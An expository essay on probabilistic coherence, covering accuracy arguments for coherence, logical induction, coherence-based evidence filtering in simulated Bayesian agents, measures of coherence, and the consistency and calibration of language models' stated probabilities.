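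For the other half of the theorem, it helps to plot the credences as a point, with the credence in A on one axis and the credence in not-A on the other. The world where A is true is the point (1, 0), and the world where it is false is (0, 1). The coherent pairs are the points on the line segment between them, because coherent credences are weighted averages of the possible truth-values. With a longer list of propositions, the segment becomes a solid with a corner for each possible combination of truth-values. Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007) credit this description of coherence to de Finetti in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*.

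The agent's point, (0.9, 0.3), lies off the line, and the nearest coherent point is (0.8, 0.2). To make a Dutch book, the bookmaker sells the agent tickets on propositions whose credences are higher than at the coherent point and buys tickets on those whose credences are lower, with stakes proportional to the differences. Here both credences are too high by 0.1, so he sells equal numbers of the two tickets.

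### A better score in every possible world

An agent can avoid a Dutch book by refusing to bet, but the accuracy theorem still applies to it. The table shows how the squared errors change when the agent moves its credences from 0.9 and 0.3 to the nearest coherent pair, 0.8 and 0.2.

| | Error for A | Error for not-A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is true, before the repair | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
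| A is true, after the repair | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| A is false, before the repair | 0.81 | 0.49 | 1.30 |
| A is false, after the repair | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.28 |

The total falls by 0.02 in both cases, so the agent can know that the new pair is more accurate without knowing whether A is true. This is because the total squared error is the squared distance from the agent's point to the corner for the actual world, and moving to the nearest point on the line, or on the solid, brings the agent closer to every corner. The total falls by at least the square of the distance moved, which here is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

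Predd and colleagues prove this for every continuous, strictly proper score and any finite list of propositions. For every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set scores better in every possible world. For a coherent set, no other set scores at least as well in every world. For other scores, the proof replaces squared distance with another measure of distance, which for log loss is the KL divergence summed over the propositions.

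The score has to be proper. Under the absolute difference, credences of 0.8 in A and 0.2 in not-A only tie with 0.9 and 0.3 (both pairs total 0.4 if A is true and 1.6 if it is false), and no coherent pair does better in both cases. Joyce, who first made the accuracy argument in 1998, later conceded that he hadn't justified all his conditions on measures of accuracy, and that they were much stronger than he needed. Two mild assumptions are enough to rule out credences above 1 or below 0. One is that moving every credence closer to the truth should improve the score. The other is that it is irrational to hold credences that another set matches in every world and beats in some. A credence of 1.2, for example, is further than 1.1 from both possible truth-values, 0 and 1. Showing that the credences in A and not-A must sum to 1 takes stronger assumptions.

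### What the repair changes

The repair improves the pair as a whole but makes one credence worse. If A is true, the squared error of the credence in A rises from 0.01 to 0.04, and the total error falls only because the credence in not-A improves by more. If A is false, the credence in not-A gets worse. The repair is therefore not guaranteed to help an agent that needs only its credence in A, perhaps because a decision depends on it.

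The repair also adds no evidence about A. It treats both numbers as equally trustworthy, which they may not be. If the 0.9 came from a week of research and the 0.3 from a careless answer to a questionnaire, it would be sensible for the agent to use that knowledge, keep the 0.9 and change the other credence to 0.1. That pair doesn't beat the original in every case, because its total squared error is 0.02 if A is true but 1.62 if A is false.

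Predd and colleagues point out that the theorem still holds if each proposition has its own proper score. An agent that gave errors about A nine times as much weight would move to 0.88 and 0.12. But the agent has to choose both the weights and the score. Under log loss the nearest coherent pair is 0.82 and 0.18, which has a larger total squared error than the original if A is false, 1.35 against 1.30. So the theorem shows that some coherent set of beliefs is better than an incoherent agent's own, but not which set the agent should adopt. It also gives the agent no reason to prefer beliefs that support one another.

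### What a limited agent doesn't know

Suppose someone has credence 0.95 that a certain number is a multiple of 91, and 0.55 that it is a multiple of 13. These credences are incoherent because 91 is 7 × 13, so every multiple of 91 is also a multiple of 13. A bookmaker who notices this can sell her a ticket that pays $1 if the number is a multiple of 91, for 95 cents, and buy a similar ticket on 13 from her for 55 cents. He is then 40 cents ahead, and whenever he has to pay her $1, she has to pay him $1 too. The nearest coherent credences are 0.75 for both, which would have a lower total squared error in every case. But she can't see that her credences need correcting, or correct them, without doing the multiplication.

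Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues point out in *Logical Induction* (2016) that an agent can meet de Finetti's condition only if it knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. A bookmaker who knows even one logical fact that the agent doesn't can offer it bets that are sure to lose money.

A coherent agent can't be unsure about arithmetic. For example, if the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7 is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so the agent must be as confident of it as of those axioms. If the claim is false, the agent must give it a credence of 0. A credence of 0.10 would be sensible for someone who hasn't calculated the digit, but it is incoherent. Bayes' rule doesn't cover how she should revise that credence as she calculates, because she observes nothing new, and a coherent agent would have nothing to calculate. The statistician I. J. Good recognized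 this problem by 1950.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show a conflict between two demands that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made of any system for assigning probabilities to hypotheses. The system's language should be rich enough for science, so it should at least include arithmetic, and its probabilities should be accessible, ideally calculable by a machine. Alfred Tarski proved that arithmetic can't define its own truths. So if every truth of arithmetic must have probability 1, no formula of arithmetic can define the probabilities, and more computing power wouldn't be enough to calculate them.

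If probability 1 is required only for statements provable from the standard axioms, a formula can define the probabilities, but still no program can calculate them, even approximately. A program that approximated them would give values near 1 to provable statements and near 0 to refutable ones. It would therefore separate all the provable statements from all the refutable ones, and logicians have proved that no program can do this.

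### A market in mathematical claims

An agent can still aim to become coherent in the limit and to have sensible credences along the way. Garrabrant and colleagues make this aim precise by treating credences as prices. The agent's credence in a mathematical claim is the price at which it will both buy and sell a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. In their algorithm, the agent writes down a finite list of prices each day and may change any of them the next.

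A deductive process, which is a growing list of established statements, gradually settles the claims. For example, the list on day n might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The list can grow extremely slowly, and the agent must assign probabilities to claims well before their proofs appear.

Traders look for mistakes in the prices. A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy for each day n, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The strategy sets how many of each ticket to buy or sell, based on that day's prices and earlier ones. A trader doesn't have to interpret the claims. For example, it might compare the price of a claim with the price of its double negation, then buy the cheaper ticket and sell the more expensive one.

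A trader's cash and tickets on a given day have a value under each way of labelling the claims true or false that fits the statements established by then and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one ticket a day. If the proof appears on day 30, the trader never has more than $15 at risk, and from then on it gains 50 cents every day.

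A trader can also profit from claims that nobody will ever settle. Suppose the deductive process establishes that at least one of two claims is true, although neither has a proof. A trader that buys ten tickets on the first at 20 cents each and ten on the second at 30 cents each spends $5 on a portfolio worth at least $10.

A logical inductor is an agent whose prices no such trader can exploit. This condition is much weaker than de Finetti's, because a logical inductor may lose money to someone who knows a fact that no efficient program could have found in time, and may lose a limited amount to anyone.

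### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Their algorithm works through the following steps each day.

1. It takes the first n traders from a list of all possible ones, so that on day n one more trader joins. If a trader's program runs past its time limit, the trader makes no trade that day.
2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It scales down a copy's trades whenever the copy might otherwise lose more than its budget.
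3. It combines all the copies into a single large trader. The copy of trader k with budget b has weight 2 to the power −(k + b), so traders late in the list start with little influence.
4. It searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain at most 2 to the power −n dollars that day, whichever claims are true.

The fourth step is possible only because trades must change continuously with prices. Suppose one trader wants to buy 0.6 − p tickets on a claim at price p, and a bigger trader wants to buy 3 × (0.2 − p). A negative number means selling. Their combined demand is 1.2 − 4p, which is zero at a price of 30 cents. In this simple case the price is a weighted average of the two traders' opinions, with the bigger trader's counting three times as much.

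With many claims, the algorithm must set all the prices at once. One way to adjust each price is to add the number of tickets the combined trader would buy at that price, counting sales as negative, and cut the result off at $0 and $1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some list of prices stays the same under this adjustment. At those prices, the combined trader buys only tickets that cost $1 and sells only tickets that cost nothing, so it can't gain. The algorithm tries lists of fractional prices until it finds one close enough.

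Continuity also deals with claims about the prices themselves, such as "the price of this claim is below 50 cents today". If traders could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at 50 cents or more, no price would balance their trades. Oakes's adversary exploits a forecaster in the same way. Traders with continuous strategies in effect see prices with only finite precision, so they must trade less and less as the price nears 50 cents. The inductor's price for such claims approaches 50 cents, and no trader can profit by betting on which side of 50 cents it falls.

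The combined trader's daily gains add up to at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which never exceeds $1. If some trader in the list exploited the market, one of its budgeted copies would too. The combined trader would then receive a fixed share of an unlimited gain, while it could lose at most $2 in total from the other copies. Its total gain would be unlimited, which contradicts the $1 limit, so no trader in the list exploits the market.

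This resembles a Bayesian mixture of experts, but a trader needs much less knowledge to be useful. It can correct just one kind of mistake, such as prices of 90 and 30 cents for a claim and its negation, whereas an expert has to predict every observation.

### Distant digits of pi

On day n, a trader has enough time to calculate the nth digit of pi, so the inductor learns to give the correct digit a price near $1 by that day. To get digits that traders can't calculate in time, Garrabrant and colleagues use the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that its value at (4, 4) is far too long to write out. Their nth claim is that the digit of pi at position Ackermann(n, n) is a 7. The claim is short, but nobody could calculate the digit in a reasonable time.

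If no trader can pick out positions where 7s are unusually common or rare, the inductor's price for the nth claim on day n approaches 10 cents as n grows. If the price kept returning to 5 cents, a trader could buy a ticket each time, wait for the claim to be settled before risking much more, and make an average profit of 5 cents a ticket. If it kept returning to 15 cents, the trader could profit by selling. The price of each claim still goes to $0 or $1 once the deductive process reaches it.

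If an efficient program can list a sequence of provable claims, the inductor learns to believe them without waiting for their proofs. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the only way to prove this for a given input is to run the program. The claims "on input n the output is 0, 1 or 2" are easy to list, and all of them are provable. The inductor's price for the nth claim on day n therefore approaches $1 as n grows, even if each input takes a billion times as long to run as the one before. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy's growing trust in Srinivasa Ramanujan. After verifying enough of Ramanujan's results, Hardy had reason to believe new ones that he could not yet prove.

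The inductor also learns how claims are related before it has learned which are true. Its prices for "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" eventually add up to about $1, because otherwise a trader could profit by buying or selling all three and waiting. It corrects this kind of incoherence only approximately, and only after an unknown number of days.

### Coherence in the limit

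Every price converges. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could buy one ticket at 40 cents, sell it at 60, and repeat. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, with provable claims at $1 and refutable ones at $0. This doesn't conflict with the result of Mercier and colleagues, because a program can calculate the daily prices but no program can calculate their limits.

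If a claim is neither provable nor refutable, its limiting price stays strictly between $0 and $1. If the price fell toward $0, a trader with $1 could buy one ticket when it dropped below 50 cents, another when it dropped below 25 cents, and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1 in total but would own more and more tickets, each of which might still be worth $1. The simpler the claim is to state, the further its limiting price has to stay from $0 and $1.

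This also lets a logical inductor learn from observation. Claims that the axioms don't settle can represent the bits an agent will see. The limiting prices are then a prior over sequences of observations, and they give every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's mixture gives it.

If "every number has property X" is true but unprovable, the inductor's caution keeps its credence in the claim below 1, even if the deductive process confirms property X for each number in turn. Many philosophers would like an agent to approach certainty in such a case, but Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can do this and also be coherent in the limit.

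### Calibration and feedback

Suppose each claim in an easily listed sequence is provable or refutable, and we collect the days n on which a logical inductor prices the nth claim at about 80 cents. If there are infinitely many such days and the fraction of true claims among them converges, it converges to about 80%. The same holds for any other way of choosing days that an efficient program could carry out, even if the program uses the prices. A logical inductor passes these tests, while Dawid's theorem guarantees only that a coherent forecaster will *expect* to pass tests like them.

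Another example with pi shows why the condition that the fraction settles down matters. Suppose claims come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each group has its own distant digit of pi, and its claims are all true if that digit is even and all false if it is odd. An agent that can't predict the digits should give each claim a credence of 50%. After seven groups there are 1,111,111 claims, a million of them in the last group. If that group's digit is even, at least 90% of the claims so far are true, and if it is odd, at most 10% are. Either way, the agent looks badly calibrated, even though its credences were the best available.

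For such sequences, the gap between the average price and the fraction of true claims is guaranteed only to come arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often. The gap converges to zero if the chosen days are far enough apart that an efficient program can work out each answer before the next prediction. Dawid's coherent forecasters depend on feedback in much the same way.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a version of the martingale property, in which the inductor's expected price for a claim on a given later day approaches the claim's price today. The result covers changes of mind that come only from thinking for longer, like the chess player's.

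### No deadline

All these guarantees concern what happens eventually. A logical inductor would still be a logical inductor if every price were set to zero for the first million days. A trader betting on distant digits of pi may have to wait longer than the age of the universe for a single ticket to pay, so a bad price can last at least that long. For a conjecture that belongs to no easily recognized pattern, the theorems guarantee very little about the price on any particular day.

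There is also no program that can calculate, for every claim and every margin, a deadline after which the price will stay within that margin of $1 if the claim is provable. With such a program, we could find out whether any claim is provable by searching for a proof while watching the price. The search would find a proof if one existed. Otherwise the price would settle below $1, and would eventually be outside some margin after that margin's deadline, which would show that the claim has no proof. But no general method for deciding what is provable exists, so the program can't exist either.

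The algorithm is also extremely slow. It simulates more traders each day, and it finds prices by trying one list of prices after another. With ten claims and prices in whole cents, there are already about 10²⁰ lists. Users can't direct it to work on a claim that matters for a decision, since it has no way of selecting what to work on. Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend it for practical use. They compare it to Solomonoff's mixture, which nobody can run but has the same basic plan as many practical methods that combine experts. One could use faster traders, such as ones whose running time grows in proportion to n, but the resulting inductor would learn fewer patterns.

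Logical induction has so far been useful mainly as a standard for thinking about limited agents. *Math for AI safety* (2026) discusses programs that decide whether to cooperate by searching for proofs about each other's behavior. Such a program treats a statement it almost had time to prove the same way as one that is probably false. The paper presents logical induction as one way to decide what probabilities such a program should give to unproved statements.

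### Learning only part of a pattern

Traders can profit from a pattern in some claims while ignoring the others. Kusum (2026) obtains a similar ability for a Bayesian mixture in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*. Suppose every second bit in a sequence repeats the bit before it, and the remaining bits follow no computable rule. A hypothesis in an ordinary mixture must predict every bit, so the partial rule isn't a hypothesis. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had shown that Solomonoff's original mixture can fail to learn this rule, though a version with rescaled probabilities learns it.

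Kusum solves this with a hypothesis that follows the rule for the repeated bits and copies the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else. An ordinary Solomonoff mixture can't contain this hypothesis, because no program can calculate the mixture's forecasts. Kusum's predictor uses a reflective oracle, the imaginary device that answers questions about programs that consult the same device. A program with this oracle can calculate the predictor's forecasts to any accuracy, so the predictor's mixture contains the hypothesis and the usual bound on log loss applies.

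Since the hypothesis and the predictor agree on the other bits, their log loss differs only on the repeated ones. If it takes 100 bits to describe the rule, including a fixed overhead, the predictor's total log loss on the repeated bits is at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69. The predictor can therefore assign the correct repeated bit a probability below 1/2 at most 100 times, regardless of how long the sequence is or what the other bits are.

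The same method works for rules that only limit the probabilities, like the incomplete hypotheses of infra-Bayesianism. If a computable rule correctly states that the chance of a 1 always lies between 0.6 and 0.8, the predictor's forecasts almost surely approach that range, even if no computable rule determines where in the range the chance lies each time. Kusum also proves a calibration property that holds on every sequence. The tests, like those for logical inductors, use approximations of the forecasts, so they can't jump at exactly 50% as Oakes's adversary does. But the predictor needs an oracle that no ordinary computer has, while a logical inductor is an ordinary, if slow, program.

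## Rejecting evidence that lowers coherence

An agent that prefers beliefs that support one another must sometimes reject evidence, which the laws of probability never require. In 2011 the OPERA experiment timed neutrinos travelling from CERN to a laboratory at Gran Sasso in Italy and found that they seemed to move faster than light. The result was well above the usual statistical threshold for a discovery, but many physicists doubted it because it contradicted relativity. Investigators eventually traced the anomaly to a faulty fibre-optic cable connection.

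Trpin and Justin contrast this with a case in which the same habit did harm. In 1913 Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge using oil drops, but his figure was slightly off because he used the wrong value for the viscosity of air. Later experimenters often got better figures, but physicists dismissed these as outliers because they disagreed with Millikan's, and the correction took decades.

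In both cases, people doubted a new number because it did not fit an accepted one. The doubters of 2011 had a much better theory to support their doubts, and someone looked for the fault.

### Measuring mutual support

To test whether protecting mutual support helps an agent, one needs a way to measure it. Tomoji Shogenji's measure compares the probability that two propositions are both true with what it would be if they were independent:

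P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

A score of 1 means that the propositions are unrelated, and a higher score means that they support each other. Erik Olsson and David Glass separately proposed a measure of overlap, which runs from 0 to 1:

P(A and B) / P(A or B)

Both measures extend to longer lists of propositions. *Why Coherence Matters* (Hartmann and Trpin, 2023) gives an example in which they disagree. Witnesses report that Mr A and Ms B both went to a party. In one version, Mr A has a 90% chance of going and Ms B avoids him, so her chance is 60% if he goes and 90% if he doesn't. In the other, Mr A has a 10% chance of going and Ms B enjoys his company, so her chance is 50% if he goes and 10% if he doesn't.

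| | She avoids him | She enjoys his company |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that both go | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| The same if they chose independently | 0.567 | 0.014 |
| Probability that at least one goes | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Shogenji score | 0.95 | 3.57 |
| Olsson–Glass score | 0.55 | 0.26 |

Hartmann and Trpin think the reports clearly fit together better in the second version, as Shogenji's measure implies. They also object that adding a proposition can never raise an Olsson–Glass score. "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety lives on the ground" fit together badly, and adding "Tweety is a penguin" should help, but it can't raise the score. Their own measure divides the Olsson–Glass score by what it would be if the propositions were independent, which gives 0.93 and 4.25 for the two parties. Philosophers have not agreed on a measure, but Trpin and Justin tried all three and got very similar results.

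### An agent with a filter

The simulated world is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events depend directly on which others, with probabilities for each dependence. The main network links clouds, rain, a sprinkler and wet grass, and has nine probabilities. The agents know the diagram, but each of their initial probability estimates is wrong by a random amount, up to a limit that varies from 0.05 to 0.4 across settings.

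In each of 50 rounds, two agents receive 100 observations of all four events and fit new probabilities to the data. One agent accepts every update. The other first finds the most probable combination of events under its new estimates and scores how well the four events support one another. If this score is lower than the score of the most probable combination under its old estimates, the agent rejects the batch and keeps the old estimates.

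Under the true probabilities, the most probable day is cloudy and rainy, with the sprinkler off and the grass wet. It has a probability of 0.32, compared with 0.11 if the four events were independent, so its Shogenji score is about 2.9.

Trpin and Justin corrupted the evidence in two ways. In the noisy settings, each reported value had a fixed chance of being flipped. In the biased settings, some observations came from another network with the wrong probabilities, as if a sprinkler factory had published data understating how often rain wets the grass. They ran each setting 30 times and measured the KL divergence between each agent's final probabilities and the true ones. The table shows how much closer to the truth the agent with the filter ended up than the agent without it. Negative numbers mean it ended up further away.

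| Evidence | Starting estimates within 0.05 | Within 0.2 | Within 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% noise | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| 15% noise | 0.24 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| 5% noise | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| 30% biased | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| 20% biased | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.14 |
| 5% biased | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.08 |

### Why the filter helps against noise

Random errors make related events look less related. With 30% noise, rain seems to fall on 55% of cloudy days instead of 80%, and the Shogenji score of the most probable day drops from 2.9 to about 1.2. An agent that starts near the truth therefore rejects most of the evidence it receives. An agent without a filter accepts the errors as accurate and ends up with a KL divergence of about 0.63. Filtering reduces this by 0.59, which removes nearly all of the error.

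This result is less impressive than it looks, because an agent whose estimates are all within 0.05 of the truth starts with a divergence of only a few hundredths and could have done about as well by ignoring all the evidence. Trpin and Justin did not include an agent that ignores all the evidence for comparison. They attribute the filter's benefit to conservatism, and note that in noisy settings both agents move in the same direction, one much more slowly. The gain shrinks as the starting estimates get worse, as one would expect if the filter mainly keeps the agent near its starting point.

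With 5% noise, the agent without a filter ends up only about 0.08 from the truth, so a filter can prevent little error. An agent with a filter also rejects corrections that it needs if its starting estimates are poor. Running 500 rounds instead of 50 hardly changed these results. A network with eight events showed the same pattern with larger effects, from a gain of 1.43 to a loss of 0.45.

Because the filter never lets the agent's coherence score fall, the agent also accepts batches that happen to exaggerate the connections between events and rejects batches that happen to understate them. Small batches vary more, which may be why the filter did worse with 20 observations per round, where the loss with 5% noise reached 0.15.

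### Why it fails against bias

With biased evidence, the filter did not improve the average result in any setting. In an earlier version of the study, *Coherence-Based Evidence Filtering*, Justin and Trpin suggested that this was because the biased data gave a more coherent picture than the truth. To rule this out, they later built a biased network with the same most probable day as the true one but a lower coherence score for that day. The filter still did harm. In one pair of runs, the agent without a filter moved steadily toward the truth while the agent with the filter moved away.

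Trpin and Justin (2025), in *Coherence and Reflective Luck*, blame skewed starting beliefs. The agent can compare new data only with what it already believes, so if those beliefs are mistaken, biased data may fit them better than accurate data do.

For example, suppose an agent is right about everything except how often the sprinkler runs on clear days, which it estimates at 15% when the true figure is 50%. It considers the most probable day to be clear and rainless, with the sprinkler off and the grass dry. That day has a Shogenji score of 3.2. The agent's beliefs rest on 300 observations, and it now receives 100 accurate ones. Its estimate for the sprinkler on clear days rises to 24%, closer to the true figure. But the most probable day is now the cloudy, rainy one, and the score falls to 2.8, so the agent rejects the batch.

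Suppose the 100 observations come instead from a source that exaggerates how often the sprinkler runs on *cloudy* days, giving 40% instead of 10%. The agent's most probable day stays the same and its score rises to 3.5, so the agent accepts the batch. Yet this source meets both of Trpin and Justin's conditions, because its most probable day is the true one and its score for that day is 2.3, below the true 2.9.

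The contrast between noise and bias comes partly from how the simulation measures them. With 30% noise, about three quarters of the observations contain at least one error, since each has four values that can flip. With 30% bias, 70% of the observations come from the true network. If the true chance that rain alone wets the grass were 90%, but the factory's data put it at 40%, an agent that got 30% of its data from the factory would settle on 75%. The KL divergence of that estimate from the truth would be only 0.03, so a filter could barely improve it.

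Justin and Trpin (2025) tested much heavier bias in *Coherentist Echo Chambers*. They simulated groups of ten agents that shared their observations, some with the filter and some without. All the agents started by believing a biased source, which at first supplied all their evidence. Its share then fell by one percentage point per round, so all the evidence was accurate from round 100 onward. By round 300, the agents without the filter had come close to the truth. Those with it still had average divergences of 0.35 to 0.71, depending on the coherence measure, the mix of agents and who could communicate with whom.

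In this study the biased source was more coherent than the truth, which Justin and Trpin acknowledge as a limitation. They defend the assumption by arguing that conspiracy theories are often simpler and more coherent than the evidence. The result shows that agents can get stuck in this way even if no one has taught them to distrust outsiders, but it doesn't show how often real groups do.

### Using all the evidence

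Both agents remain probabilistically coherent, because any Bayesian network with its probabilities filled in obeys the laws of probability, but the filter violates the martingale property. If the patient with a 1% chance of having a medical condition plans to accept a positive test result and disregard a negative one, she should expect her credence after the test to average 0.019, almost twice its current value.

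Selective updating also violates the Principle of Total Evidence, which requires an agent to use all the evidence it has when it estimates a probability. Rudolf Carnap defended the principle in 1947, and I. J. Good did so in 1967. One reason to accept it comes from Greaves and Wallace's theorem, which implies that an agent that plans to ignore an observation relevant to its beliefs expects to be less accurate than if it conditionalized.

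Trpin and Justin reply that the principle concerns genuine evidence, while their agents receive data that may be false. On this reading, the filter helps an agent decide what counts as evidence. But an agent can conditionalize on having received a report, such as the hotel clerk's, without believing it. The filter discards a rejected batch completely, so a hundred rejected batches that all support the same conclusion have no more effect than one. Even the stubborn agents in Papadamos and Gierasimczuk's simulations kept count of the observations they ignored.

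A better defence treats the drop in coherence as higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable one's reasoning or other evidence is. The standard example is a pilot who learns that she may be short of oxygen. This gives her a reason to distrust her fuel calculation, though it isn't evidence about how much fuel she has. In Trpin and Justin's account, a drop in coherence similarly gives an agent a reason to distrust the new data. They compare it to a test of statistical significance, which also helps scientists judge how far to trust a result.

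Some philosophers deny that higher-order evidence should override ordinary evidence. Trpin and Justin suggest it can do so when it bears on how accurate the agent's methods are likely to be. Their filter does poorly by that standard, because whether a drop in coherence indicates bad data depends on the agent's starting beliefs and the type of error. They conclude that coherence is "not a particularly useful form of higher-order evidence".

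### When agreement indicates truth

Philosophers had already studied whether mutual support makes beliefs more likely to be true. Suppose two witnesses independently say that John committed a crime. Each either knows who did it or picks a suspect at random. The Shogenji score of their agreement is 10 with ten equally likely suspects and 2 with two, because agreement on one name out of ten is less likely to happen by chance. The table shows the probability that John is guilty.

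| Chance that each witness knows | Ten suspects | Two suspects |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 90% |
| 20% | 58% | 69% |
| 0% | 10% | 50% |

Agreement among witnesses who know nothing is not evidence that their reports are true, however striking the agreement is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes from the debate between followers of C. I. Lewis and Laurence BonJour that, under the usual definition of independence, agreement can make reports more credible only if they already have some credibility.

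The other two rows illustrate a theorem that Olsson published in 2005. In them, the more coherent testimony is more likely to be true when the witnesses are fairly reliable, but less likely when they aren't. Olsson proved that one can construct such a reversal for any measure that gives different scores to different cases of complete agreement between two witnesses. The theorem doesn't apply to the Olsson–Glass measure, which always gives complete agreement a score of 1. But an earlier theorem by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann does. They found two sets of three propositions for which the reliability of the sources determines which set is more probable. So no measure based only on the probabilities of the propositions can always rank the more probable set higher, even when the sources are independent and equally reliable.

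Coherence could still be a fallible guide to truth. Staffan Angere found in computer simulations that, for almost all the established measures of coherence, a more coherent set is usually also more probable. Hartmann and Trpin generated random sets of two to seven propositions and tested how well coherence separates the sets whose propositions are all true from the rest. All four overlap measures they tested, including their own, did better than chance, but none came close to separating the sets perfectly.

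They also required that each proposition have some true evidence in its favour, since fairy tales can be very coherent even though they are false. Similarly, Trpin and Justin's filter works best when the agent's beliefs are already close to the truth.

### An agent that expects errors

One of Trpin and Justin's agents accepts every observation as true and the other rejects whole batches, but neither takes into account how often its data are wrong. An agent with a model of its sensors, like the robot whose model includes the chance that a T-junction looks like an L-junction, can do better than either.

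Suppose that before the neutrino result was announced, a physicist thought there was one chance in a million that neutrinos can travel faster than light, and one in a thousand that an experiment of this kind has a hidden fault that would make them appear to do so. After the announcement, her credence that they can travel faster than light should be about one in a thousand, and she should be almost certain that there is a fault, which gives her good reason to check the cables.

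Her credence has still risen a thousandfold, so she hasn't ignored the result. If a second experiment with no equipment in common found the same thing, her credence should rise to about 50%, and after a third it should be 99.9%. An agent that rejected each result for disagreeing with relativity would never reach that credence. The physicists who dismissed corrections to Millikan's value failed to let evidence accumulate in this way.

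An agent that knows the error rate can also correct for random noise. The sprinkler in the simulation runs on 30% of days, but with 30% noise it seems to run on 42%. If an event really happens with frequency p and each report is wrong with probability e, the reported frequency is p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. Solving for p gives

p = (reported frequency − e) / (1 − 2e)

which here is (0.42 − 0.30) / 0.40 = 0.30. With the 5,000 observations that each agent received, this estimate would typically be within about two percentage points of the truth. The same approach works for combinations of events, though less precisely. Unlike the filter, it doesn't need good starting beliefs.

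The agent may not even need to know the error rate in advance. Four events have 16 possible combinations, which gives 15 independent frequencies. The unknowns are the network's nine probabilities and the error rate, ten in all, so in principle the data can usually determine them. (They can't if half the reports are wrong, because the reports are then pure noise.)

Bias is harder to handle. If an unknown share of the observations comes from a second network, there are 19 unknowns and still only 15 frequencies, so different combinations of truth and bias can fit the data equally well. If each batch came entirely from one source, the agent could learn to tell the two sources apart by comparing batches, but it still wouldn't know which to believe.

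The agent needs information from outside the data to do that. Justin and Trpin note that such information often exists in science, where one might expect poor studies to be noisy and industry-funded ones to favour the sponsor. An agent that knows who paid for a study can discount the result on that basis, whether or not it fits what the agent already believes.

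## Consistency and calibration of language models' stated probabilities

Trpin and Justin could read their simulated agents' credences directly from the program. To find the probability a language model assigns to an event, one usually has to ask, and the model generates a number such as "70%" as text, like the rest of its answer. The model also has internal quantities that one could reasonably call its confidence, such as the probability it assigns to the word "yes" before producing it, or a value that a probe recovers from its activations. These quantities need not match each other or the number the model writes.

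*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares stated confidence with internal probabilities in 30 models on ten tasks, and describes stated confidence as a "lossy channel" from the internal probabilities. The two tend to correlate more strongly on easier tasks and in stronger models. Prompts that encourage a confident attitude can raise stated confidence without strengthening this correlation.

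Andrews and Sarkar point out that testing whether stated probabilities are coherent tests the model's answers. It may not reveal what the model believes in any deeper sense, but the answers still matter because people act on them.

Early chat models gave probabilities that violated the laws of probability in a systematic way. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. One of their tests relies on the rule that the probability of rain plus the probability of cold without rain must equal the probability of rain or cold. The models' estimates of the first two probabilities tended to add up to more than their estimate of the third, as people's estimates do.

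The favoured explanation is that each answer is pulled toward 50%, as if the model had combined a small sample with a prior. If the correct probabilities are 0.30 and 0.20 for the two parts of an event and 0.50 for the whole, and each answer moves a fifth of the way toward 0.50, the answers become 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50. The parts then add up to 0.60, which is more than the whole. Larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

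### Betting against stock forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar use de Finetti's theorem to grade newer models by expressing their incoherence as an amount of money. They gave each model a stock's last 60 daily returns, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and asked about the next day's return. It could be below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, or above 1. These four ranges and their combinations make 14 events. The model answered each question in a separate session, as if different users had asked. They then used a linear program, a standard method for finding the best choice under linear constraints, to search for the set of bets with the largest guaranteed profit.

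In one case the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return from −1 to 0, 0.3833 to a return from 0 to 1, and 0.8167 to a return from −1 to 1. The probabilities of the two smaller ranges add up to 0.7833. At these probabilities, a bettor can buy a third of a $1 ticket on each smaller range, for 26.11 cents in total, and sell a third of a ticket on the whole range for 27.22 cents. Whenever he has to pay out on the whole range, one of the tickets he bought pays him the same amount, so he keeps 1.11 cents whatever the stock does, on tickets with a total face value of $1.

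The profit of 0.0111 is also the distance from the model's forecasts to the nearest coherent set, measured by the largest change to any single forecast. Moving each of the three forecasts by 0.0111, to about 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, makes them coherent.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was the most coherent of the 15 models tested, with an average sure profit of 0.2 cents per dollar staked. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, at 20 cents. Brier scores varied far less, from 0.197 to 0.216. Models with more coherent forecasts also tended to have more accurate ones (rank correlation 0.91).

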